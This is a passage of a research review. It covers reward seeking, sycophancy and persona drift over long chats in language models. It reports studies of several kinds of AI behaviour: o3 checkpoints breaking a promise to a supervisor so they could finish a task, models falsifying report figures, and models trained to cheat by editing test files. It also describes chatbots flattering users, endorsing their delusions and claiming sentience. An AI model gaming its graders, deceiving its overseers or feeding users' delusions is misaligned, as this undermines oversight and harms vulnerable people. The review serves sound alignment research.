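Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints (saved sets of weights) from a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities, and none of the checkpoints had received safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of four parties in both directions. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation that served as a control.

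Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had only become more obedient to any authority they had read about, those gaps should have grown too. The rise was clear on short Python problems but small and uncertain in some comparisons on two of the other tests, and the researchers don't know why.

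They then tested honesty instead of style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its programming task. This time the documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
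|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 in log-odds at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so documents describing a grader that rewards finishing changed its behaviour very little, while those describing a grader that rewards honesty changed it a great deal, even though they also said that the leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. In a second test, where the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

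### Does the test measure what it should?

The researchers checked the method on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the test identified the right party each time. On three harder sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute the failure to incomplete training, since that version had learned its role least reliably and the original model already favoured the grader.

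A more demanding test used two models that the safety group Redwood Research had trained independently. Both had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the files that tested their work. The average grader gap on comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the increase suggests that these models had learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders as well as the specific trick. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi.

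These results are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model base its behaviour on its idea of the grader. It is uncertain how far they apply to a chatbot that has been talking to someone for weeks. The o3 evidence comes from coding tasks and from one training run without safety training. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and suggest that a model might reason about graders when programming but rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat. The lack of safety training may matter less than it seems, since the 33-point gap was found in a model that OpenAI had released to the public.

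Evidence from another company suggests weaker effects in everyday use. A reader's comment on the forum version of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* quotes Anthropic's safety report on two of its 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic found internal signs that a model expected grading, but they were weaker in deployment than in the relevant training environments. Suppressing them reduced some behaviour that graders encourage, mostly habits of style and presentation.

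### Turner's distinction

Turner returned to the subject in December 2025, seven months before the study appeared, because people kept asking him whether models that cheat on their tasks had proved him wrong. He thinks the question conflates two behaviours that researchers call reward hacking. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program. In reward optimisation, a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Turner thinks almost all the observed cases are specification gaming.

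Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model gradually into rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is strong evidence against a general tendency to tamper with rewards, at least in that model. It has less bearing on whether a model chooses actions because they will score well, while leaving the reward mechanism alone. Turner also counts this as reward optimisation. He said that there was no experimental data on it, and that a model's written reasoning couldn't provide any, because "to get higher reward" may be a loose way of saying "to do well".

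The OpenAI and Apollo study provides some of the missing data. When a model changes its quotation marks to suit a grader, its behaviour changes because its belief has changed. That is better evidence of motive than anything the model writes about itself. The behaviour isn't specification gaming, because the model hasn't exploited a loophole or tampered with anything.

Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He has withdrawn one of his earlier arguments, that a system would have to become motivated by reward early in training, before it had a concept of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen any reasoning about reward that they already do. They may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and come to behave that way. He also thinks developers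 who wanted a reward optimiser could easily make one, perhaps just by telling a model to be one.

He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser spontaneously. He says he would be proved wrong if a model chose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. The model would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and the behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that taught it to maximise reward. Disproving a second prediction would also require the effect to appear in a model that has read nothing about AI, persist after the stereotypes are removed, or be traceable to reinforcement learning alone.

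The July 2026 results do not meet these conditions. The checkpoint that broke its promise did so to complete its task, and no model in the style tests interfered with a reward signal. The answer of 4 to a request for an odd number looks like seeking reward without completing the task, but it is a single chosen transcript. Turner's predictions and the study's findings can therefore both be true. The condition about tampering hardly matters in a plain chat, because there is no reward signal to tamper with, though a model could still aim its replies at a grader it imagines.

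### What a goal would predict about a long chat

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers what a reward-seeking model would do when nothing is rewarding it, and finds the answer ambiguous. Such a model might act as though it were still in training, because it can't be sure that it isn't. In that case, convincing it that nobody will ever score a particular conversation should change its replies, whereas a habit of flattery would persist. Convincing the model would be difficult, and Redwood Research expects the same difficulty with "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training to see what it does.

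A goal held in frozen weights is the same at turn 200 as at turn 1, so it can't by itself explain why a chat gets worse. The natural candidate for what changes is the information about the user in the transcript, just as the second network uses unrewarded pulls to detect that the levers have swapped. If so, a short note containing the same information should have much the same effect as the two hundred turns. The memory notes in Williams, Carroll and colleagues' manipulation experiment did have this kind of effect, but training had directly rewarded their model for responding to those notes, so a learned rule would explain the result as well as a goal would.

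The contrastive method offers a cleaner test. In the migraine example, researchers could train one copy of the model on documents in which graders reward agreement and users want to be corrected, and a second copy on documents in which the reverse is true. Both copies would then receive the twenty warm turns and the claim. If the warm turns trigger a habit of agreeing, both copies should agree about 80% of the time. If the model is aiming at a grader's approval, the first might agree 90% of the time and the second 30%. When a reader of the forum version asked whether the technique could measure sycophancy, its developers said they thought so but had not explored such uses much. Testing whether a model aims at the *user's* approval would require a different pair of beliefs, one about what pleases users and one about what graders reward.

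A model pursuing a goal might also give up some approval now to gain more later. Redwood Research distinguishes a model that seeks reward over a whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward, from one that cares only about the return on its current action. If the first kind treated an entire conversation as one episode, it might contradict a user at turn 10 so that its praise would carry more weight at turn 100. A model that cared only about its current reply would have no reason to do this, and a habit of flattery would not lead to it either. In the hedge fund manager example, ChatGPT had a chance to make the same kind of sacrifice on a larger scale and did not take it. This counts against a far-sighted goal, but a model that wanted approval only for its current reply would have done the same.

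Such a short-sighted goal would be hard to tell from a habit until the usual way of achieving it stopped working. Suppose a user says that compliments annoy them. A model with only a habit of complimenting people might continue, or stop because the user asked it to. A model pursuing approval would look for another way to get it, perhaps by praising the user's independence of mind. Even this would not be conclusive, because people flatter one another that way, and the model was trained on many of their conversations.

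## What drives the change in behaviour as a chat grows longer

Because the weights are frozen, any change in behaviour over a long chat must come from the history, x_t, which changes in several ways at once. It gets longer, which puts more text between the latest message and the instructions at the top. The user may have moved on to a new topic. The model's own replies make up more and more of the text. Weeks of conversation can also change what the user believes and how they write.

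In the migraine example, twenty warm turns raised the chance of agreement from 30% to 80%. The extra length, the friendly tone of the recent messages or the model's twenty earlier agreements could each explain the rise. The wording of the claim could not explain it, because both users typed the same words. Real chats rarely include such a control, and all four factors usually change together.

### Length on its own

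Another experiment in *DelusionEval* comes closest to a controlled test of length. Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the study's short excerpts from delusional chats but added earlier messages from the same conversation before each one, so the user's latest message and the exchanges just before it stayed the same. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies without the extra messages and in 41.1% with 350 of them.

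A longer history also contains more of the original chatbot's bad replies, which the model might imitate. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that controlled for how often the same behaviour had appeared in the chatbot's earlier replies. Each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points and the rate of professed friendship or love by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. Sycophancy, the fault people most often blame on long chats, showed no clear change.

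However, the extra messages contained the user's earlier theories and distress, which the regression did not account for, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of the earlier content. The self-harm figures are also based on excerpts from only six people. The 30.0% figure covers all of those excerpts, while the 41.1% figure covers only those with 350 earlier messages to add.

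Length doesn't affect every model the same way, since the long transcript that Nicholls and colleagues used made GPT-4o more dangerous and two newer models more careful.

OpenAI's results support the same conclusion. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company changed ChatGPT's training so that it would connect a request with warning signs from earlier in the chat. In tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The tests were internal and used difficult cases. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. For risks that emerge across separate chats, OpenAI also added short safety notes about earlier conversations to the context.

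The fault OpenAI was correcting is almost the reverse of persona drift. Old text has too little influence on a model that misses an early hint of suicidal intent, and too much on one that adopts a user's delusion after 300 messages. Both faults get worse as a chat grows longer, so a single figure for "performance in long chats" would not distinguish between them.

### Instructions that fade

A longer chat could change behaviour partly by weakening the influence of instructions at the start of the context. For each token it processes, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point, and these weights add up to 1. If every token received the same weight, a 200-token instruction would get 20% of the total in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.4% in a context of 50,000. Trained models don't spread their attention evenly and can pick out an important line from a long text, but a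 longer text has more tokens that can take weight away from that line.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, then compares ways to prevent this. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four AI judges rated the student's symptoms on an 18-item clinical questionnaire. The study defined drift as movement of the student's behaviour away from the description in the prompt.

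Repeating the full persona description during the conversation reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Repeating either on a fixed schedule worked about as well as waiting until the ratings had slipped.

If distance from the instructions were the only cause, placing a fresh copy of them right before a reply should have removed nearly all the drift from that reply. The experiment can't quite test this, because each copy stayed in the context for only one reply, while the ratings covered every reply. Fading probably explains more than the 35–38%, but it is unclear how much more.

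The most effective method reduced drift by 87%. In this method, another model compared the student's latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a short correction, such as an instruction to show more of a particular symptom. It based these corrections on the same 18 items that determined the final score, so part of the reduction came from coaching for the test.

Fading can affect only what is written in the context. For example, a line in ChatGPT's hidden instructions that forbids ungrounded flattery might have less effect as the chat grows. But the model's default character comes mostly from training, and the weights θ stay the same however long the chat gets.

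Drift also doesn't necessarily keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured it in repeated rewriting tasks and simulated customer-service conversations, and found that it levelled off. Interventions such as reminders could change the level at which it settled. In an invented example where each turn adds one unit of drift and corrects a fifth of what had already built up, the total is about 4.5 after ten turns and never exceeds 5. A model's behaviour may therefore change a lot in the first ten turns of a chat and very little in the next hundred.

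### The Assistant Axis

Persona drift also happens when there are no instructions to fade. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured it from the internal activity of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote prompts that told each model to play one of 275 characters, ranging from a consultant to a ghost, and asked every character the same 240 questions. For each character, they averaged the model's activity, a long list of numbers, over its answers. They did the same for answers that the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference between two averages:

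v = (average activity as the default assistant) − (average activity over all the characters)

Projecting the activity behind any reply onto v gives a number that is high when the model's state is typical of the assistant and low when it is closer to that of the other characters. Consultants and analysts are near the assistant's end, while ghosts, hermits and bards are near the other end.

To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers shifted the models' activity along it while they answered. Models pushed away from the assistant's end took on other identities more readily. When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After the push, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

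The researchers then ran conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 each of coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. Another AI model played the user, and the tested model had no system prompt. The tested model stayed close to the assistant's end in the coding and writing conversations. In the therapy-like and philosophical ones, all three tested models moved well away from it, whichever of three models played the user. Coding conversations had just as many turns, so the number of turns can't explain the difference.

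### Does drift build up inside the model?

Lu and colleagues also tested how well a user's message predicts the position of the model's next reply on the axis, using embeddings of about 15,000 messages. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

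Two simple models show why this matters. In both, a_t is the position at turn t and f(u_t) is the effect of the user's latest message.

Drift that accumulates: a_t = a_(t−1) + f(u_t)

Drift with no carry-over: a_t = f(u_t) + noise

If drift accumulated, the latest message would determine the change in position from one turn to the next, but the position itself would also depend on every earlier message. Without carry-over, the latest message largely determines the position, and the change is harder to predict because it also depends on the previous message. The results look much more like the second case. Even the low figure of 0.10 is consistent with it, since the no-carry-over model gives an R² of 0.12 for the change if the latest message explains 65% of the variation in position and the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented but reasonable value).

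This counts against the idea that a long emotional conversation gradually wears down the model's character. On the no-carry-over account, the model is far from its usual character at turn 15 because of the kind of message it received at that turn. Messages that moved it away included confessions of vulnerability, demands that it describe its inner experience, and complaints that it was still hedging. Practical questions and editing requests kept it close to its usual assistant character.

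But the user's message depends on the history, as Lu and colleagues point out. Someone who complains at turn 12 that the model is "still hedging" is reacting to eleven earlier replies. The history can therefore affect the model through the user's message, and the regression would attribute that whole effect to the latest message. The messages also came from all four kinds of conversation, so some of their predictive power may come from distinguishing coding from therapy. Sending the same late message in a fresh chat would show how much of its effect remains without the history.

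The researchers did replay a few conversations with the user's messages held fixed while changing the model's internal state. Whenever the activity h fell below a chosen level τ on the axis, they raised it back to that level:

h ← h + v · (τ − h·v), if h·v < τ

In one of these conversations, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With the limit in place, it answered the same user messages more cautiously and did not encourage the belief. So whether a model replies badly depends on its state as it reads the user's messages, not only on the messages themselves. These cases were hand-picked, though, and all of the conversations involved simulated users and models much less capable than the best commercial ones.

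### The model's own earlier replies

A model that tends to repeat what is in its context will also repeat itself, and each new reply adds to the text it can copy. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to measure how strongly this happens in real conversations. They used chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, largely the same collection that supplied the excerpts for *DelusionEval*. An AI system classified about 390,000 messages, labelling 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' as endorsing a delusion.

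The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every such message raises the chance of another one and the effect fades over the following turns. They estimated the effect's size and half-life separately for each direction of influence. Sizes are in log-odds, where an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds, and half-lives are in turns taken by whoever is being influenced.

| Influence | Initial strength of one message | Half-life | Average over the logs |
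|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 turns | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 turns | 0.38 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 turns | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 turns | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user has a very strong effect on the chatbot, but it fades quickly, from 5.68 to about 0.28 after two turns of decay. Over the same two turns, the effect of the chatbot's own message falls only from 1.25 to about 0.73. Because this effect decays slowly, it accumulates. If the chatbot endorses a delusion in every reply, the combined effect is about four times that of the latest reply alone. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion.

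Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps a delusion going after the user has set it in motion. They describe this as temporal dependence, not proof of cause. A topic that persists over many turns could produce much the same pattern. If a user and a chatbot spend thirty turns on a theory that reality is a simulation, the delusional replies will cluster and predict one another, even if none of them influences the next.

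Removing the model's replies from the context is a more direct test. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compared the full history with several shorter versions, including one that kept only the user's messages and one that also kept a one-sentence summary of each reply. The next answer was often about as good with a shorter version. In one example, a user switched from one data-plotting method, UMAP, to another, t-SNE. The model carried over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug when its previous reply was in the context, but it wrote correct code when that reply was removed.

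Earlier replies can therefore do harm that the user's messages alone would not. The comparison concerns general answer quality, and nobody seems to have run it on conversations in which a chatbot comes to endorse a delusion. Running it on the *DelusionEval* excerpts would be easy.

### Models that talk to copies of themselves

A model's behaviour can also change over a conversation with no human present. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes an earlier finding from Anthropic that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, over 90% of the conversations went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in symbols and very few words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process keeps settling into from different starting points.

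Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in more ordinary discussions. Two copies of a model argued opposite sides of each of 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. The researchers turned every reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, which left mostly style and approach. The conversations started close together and moved apart, and each model's conversations tended to end in their own region.

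To measure how distinct these regions were, they divided the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final replies. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and they interpret any score above 1 as a sign of separation. That reading is too generous. The average squared distance between two groups A and B equals

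spread of A + spread of B + squared distance between their centres

Dividing this by the spread of A gives a score of at least 1. Two groups that overlap completely and have equal spreads score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2, so their scores alone are poor evidence of a separate region.

The controls are more convincing. Conversations still ended in model-specific regions when the researchers replaced the two opposing roles with neutral ones. Selected debates returned to similar regions when repeated with three different random seeds, and another method of computing embeddings gave a similar pattern. The models also differed recognisably in style. Claude Haiku, for example, commented on the conversation itself much more than the others.

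A conversation between copies of a model, with frozen weights and no human user, can move far from its starting point and end somewhere characteristic of that model. But the copies did not consistently push each other towards more extreme opinions. In the neutral version, each model's stated view settled at a level particular to that model.

The partner still affects how a model's replies change. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had talked to a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest towards its partners and Claude Haiku moved least. A human user presumably has some similar influence, and can also change their own mind.

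### The chat logs of harmed users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of what these conversations contain. The researchers collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them members of a support group. Most of the chats whose model is known were with GPT-4o. The researchers used an AI system to label each message for 28 kinds of behaviour, after refining its instructions by comparing its labels with their own.

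Over 80% of the chatbots' messages contained at least one marker of sycophancy (over 70% in a chart that averages across participants). This broad category includes restating what the user has said to show understanding, which most people would not call flattery and which appeared in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. But 37.5% of the messages told users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

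Declarations of romantic interest and claims by the chatbot to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. The regression behind this finding used the content of a message to predict how many more messages would follow, not the reverse. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages. People may keep talking because a conversation has turned romantic, in which case its length is partly a result of the change in behaviour.

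After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in return within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

This evidence cannot show that sycophancy caused the delusions. Everyone in the sample had volunteered an account of harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. They had no comparison group of people who talked to the same chatbots for just as long and were not harmed. If 80% of the messages in such a group's chats were also sycophantic, that rate would be normal for GPT-4o and would not explain who was harmed. The two other studies based on these logs have the same limitation, so their findings do not count as independent confirmation.

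### A spiral without an adapting chatbot

A conversation can escalate even if the chatbot follows the same rule throughout. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, using a simulated user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The user is unsure about a false claim, for instance that vaccines are dangerous. In each round she voices an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current belief in it, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. A fixed share π of its replies (unrelated to the policy π_θ) are sycophantic, meaning they present whatever evidence best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it. The rest report a real piece of evidence chosen at random. The user takes every reply to be an honest report.

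Real evidence points the right way 60% of the time. A report that supports the false claim therefore has a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it isn't. Suppose the user starts at 50% and happens to voice the false claim, and the chatbot validates it. Her new belief is

P(claim | reply) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

The chatbot hasn't changed, but in the next round the user voices the false claim 60% of the time instead of 50%, so a sycophantic reply is more likely to support it. Each supporting reply multiplies the odds she gives the claim by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each opposing reply divides them by 1.5. Her belief in the claim reaches 77% once supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by three, and passes 99% once they outnumber them by twelve.

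A chatbot that is always sycophantic follows the same rule at turn 100 as at turn 1, and only the messages it is answering change. The share of its replies supporting the false claim follows the user's belief, so it also rises from 50% to 77% and then to 99%. To someone reading the transcript, the chatbot would seem to grow steadily more committed to a delusion.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of sycophancy, π. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became 99% sure of the false claim. With one that was always sycophantic, she became that sure of the false claim in half the conversations and of the truth in the other half, depending on which side she happened to voice first. Even π = 0.1 led to delusion more often than the impartial chatbot did. A chatbot that invented evidence at random caused delusion less often than one that invented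 evidence to support the user's opinion, which confirms that the feedback through her opinions matters.

Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. One restricted the chatbot to true facts, but it could still select the convenient ones. The other made the user aware that the chatbot might be flattering her, so she could estimate how often it did and discount its replies accordingly. When between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. More frequent flattery was easier for her to detect.

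The simulation shows that a spiral can happen without the chatbot adapting, but it can't show how often real spirals work this way. Its user considers a single yes-or-no question and talks to nobody else. Mehta and colleagues' estimates are at least consistent with the simulation, since users were more likely to endorse a delusion after the chatbot had done so.

### A comparison that would separate the drivers

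Researchers could test most of these explanations by editing transcripts. They would take long conversations, chosen without regard to their endings, add the same test message to each, and sample many replies from one frozen model. They would then repeat this, changing one part of the history at a time.

| Possible driver | Change to the transcript | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Replace the whole history with unrelated exchanges of equal length | The test message and the number of tokens |
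| Recent messages | Replace the user's last few messages with neutral ones | The older history |
| The model's own replies | Replace them with balanced replies of equal length | Every message from the user |
| Change in the user | Word the test message as the user would have at turn 1, then as they would at turn 200 | The whole history before it |

In the migraine example, suppose that the model's rate of agreement rises from 30% to 80% after the real history, but only to 35% after unrelated text of the same length and to 45% when balanced replies replace its own. Length alone would then account for 5 points of the rise, and removing the model's own agreement would undo 35. The separate effects need not add up to 50 points, because one driver may strengthen another. For instance, fading instructions might matter only when there are agreeable replies to copy.

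With 100 replies per condition, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two conditions by up to 7 points, and 400 replies would halve that. The researchers would also need many different transcripts, since a result from one conversation may not hold for another. Results can also depend on the interface and the date of testing. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 and found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as in the ordinary chat window. When they retested one programming interface two months later under the same model name, its behaviour had reversed.

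Kirgis and colleagues also found that averages can hide when a behaviour occurs in a conversation. In the chat window, the two models referred users to outside help about equally often overall but at different points. The test message should therefore appear at several depths, such as turns 5, 20, 50 and 200, not only at the end.

Editing the model's earlier replies has a limit, because the user's later messages respond to the original replies. If researchers substitute balanced replies, a message such as "I'm so glad you agree" no longer makes sense. They would have to remove or rewrite such messages, and rewriting them changes a second driver, the user's messages, along with the model's replies.

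Edited transcripts also can't show how the user came to change. That requires live conversations, with people randomly assigned to a more or less sycophantic chatbot. Mehta and colleagues note that provoking delusions this way would be unethical. It would be safer to study a low-stakes belief, such as a writer's belief about how well their short story would do in a competition. Researchers could ask the writer every few turns how confident they are, then check whether their confidence rose before or after the chatbot's praise did.

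## Whether the user's approval works as a reward inside the chat

A user's message can contain a claim, a reaction to the model's last reply, or both. A user who writes "Brilliant, so my diet does cure migraines" is restating a belief about the diet and praising the reply. If a frozen model treats such reactions as a score, the kinds of reply that won praise will become more common because they won praise, and the kinds that annoyed the user will become rarer. The user would then be scoring replies in an ordinary chat, as the judge scored the essays.

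The main rival explanation is that the model treats the user's claims as evidence and gives them too much weight. Bayes' rule says how far a claim should move someone's confidence. In log-odds,

confidence after = confidence before + w · log(likelihood ratio)

where the likelihood ratio is how much more often people make the claim when it is true than when it is false. An ideal reasoner has w = 1. Suppose that a model asked neutrally about the migraine diet would endorse it 15% of the time, and that people assert such claims 1.5 times as often when they are true. Treating the model's rate of agreement as its confidence, a user's assertion should raise that rate to 21%. If the rate rises to 30%, the model is giving the assertion about 2.2 times its proper weight.

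| Change to the chat | If approval works as a reward | If claims get too much weight |
|---|---|---|
| An expert makes the claim instead of the user | Less agreement | More agreement |
| The user will never see the answer | Less agreement | No change |
| The user wishes for an answer without asserting it | More agreement | No change |
| The user praises one kind of reply | More replies of that kind | No change |
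| The praise stops | The model tries other kinds of reply | No change |

### The same claim from different sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested the first two rows of the table. They gave multiple-choice questions on academic subjects to the Luna and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and kept the questions that the models answered correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing the wrong answer that another model had found most plausible. Depending on the version, the endorsement came from the user (for example, "I believe the answer is C"), a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

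The models often switched to a wrong answer no matter who endorsed it, but they did so far more often for credible sources than for the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave its accuracy as 90% than when the figure was 50% or 20%. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually chose the source's. A model seeking the user's approval would have little reason to follow a professor who isn't in the conversation rather than the user.

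One result fits the approval account better. The models followed the user's opinion more often than that of the user's friend, although nothing in the prompt suggested that either knew more. The models may have been seeking the user's approval, or they may have had a trained habit of accepting what users say. They may also have given the friend's opinion less weight because it came second-hand.

### When the user will not see the answer

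To test the second row, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it and the user could never find out the answer. The user's false belief shifted the models towards the wrong answer by a similar amount in both conditions.

The models might have ignored the instructions, so the researchers quizzed them about who would see the answer. They also added a points game to the same prompts. In one version, choosing RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while choosing SAFE always earned 0.4. The best choice depended on whether the user would receive the response, so the researchers could test whether the models were able to act on what they had been told.

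This is good evidence that the models were not giving the wrong answer in order to please a particular reader. It is weaker evidence against approval as a motive in general, because the models were told in the prompt, in both conditions, that only factual correctness would affect the score. A reward-seeking model might value approval as a way to get a high score, but it would have had no reason to flatter the user in either condition.

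A model may also not believe what it is told about its audience. It can use a stated rule in a points game without believing it, just as a person can play a board game by its rules. Finally, training on people's ratings could have left the model with a habit of agreeing no matter who is reading. The test would then also find no difference, even though approval during training had produced the habit.

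### Resistance to users or resistance to everyone

If deference to users is part of a general readiness to revise answers, models that resist users should also resist better sources. Shapira and colleagues checked this on questions the model had already answered. Half were questions it had answered correctly, followed by an endorsement of a wrong answer, and half were questions it had got wrong, followed by an endorsement of the right one.

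Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source endorsed the same answers, Opus 5 adopted them only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A test that measured only agreement with users would rank Opus 5 far above Sonnet 5, even though Opus 5 also rejected many useful corrections. Instructions to be less sycophantic mentioned only the user, but the more they reduced a model's agreement with the user, the more they also reduced its agreement with credible sources (a correlation of 0.87 across the four models).

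### Removing a thousand weights

The two kinds of deference might rise and fall together without having a common cause inside the model. To find out, Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights that support sycophancy in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples in which each model had given way to a user and estimated how much setting any single weight w to zero would suppress those replies:

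score(w) = average of −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ is the model's loss on the sycophantic reply, which is higher when the reply is less probable. The derivative measures how quickly the loss changes with w, and setting w to zero changes w by −w, so the product approximates the resulting change in the loss. The researchers excluded weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one weight in ten million.

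On new questions, Llama gave way to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen did so 29.4% of the time, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made almost no difference, and scores on general tests stayed close to the originals. The models also became less responsive to reliable sources, including those correcting a mistake, although none of the examples used to choose the weights involved such a source.

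The researchers then repeated the search using only examples in which a model had followed a reliable source. Of the 1,000 weights this search found, 38.8% were also in the sycophancy set in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. Repeating the sycophancy search with fresh examples gave overlaps of 84.7% and 69.9%, roughly the most one could expect. A search based on recalling facts, with no claims in the prompt, gave an overlap of about 1%. So the two behaviours rely on partly overlapping sets of weights.

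Some of the shared weights may do something simpler than weighing evidence, such as copying an answer named in the prompt. In Llama, removing the shared weights reduced the effect of a user's false assertion by 35% in log-odds, but reduced the effect of doubt about a correct answer by only 11%, and doubt names no alternative to copy. This explanation fits Qwen less well, because the two reductions were nearly equal (42% and 39%).

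The same measurements show how much a model can overweight a user's opinion. A user's bare opinion raised the log-odds of a wrong answer in the original Llama by 5.59, which multiplies the odds by about 270. A source that is right 90% of the time on four-option questions, with its errors spread evenly over the other options, would justify a factor of only 27. The probability that a model writes a given answer letter is at best a rough guide to its confidence, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

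### Pressure that carries no evidence

Shapira and colleagues also tried prompts in which the user only expressed a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" a particular option. A wish is not evidence about a school science question, so a model that only over-weighted evidence should ignore it. Llama gave way to wishes 57.7% of the time, about as often as to opinions. Qwen gave way to wishes 73.6% of the time, much more often than to opinions.

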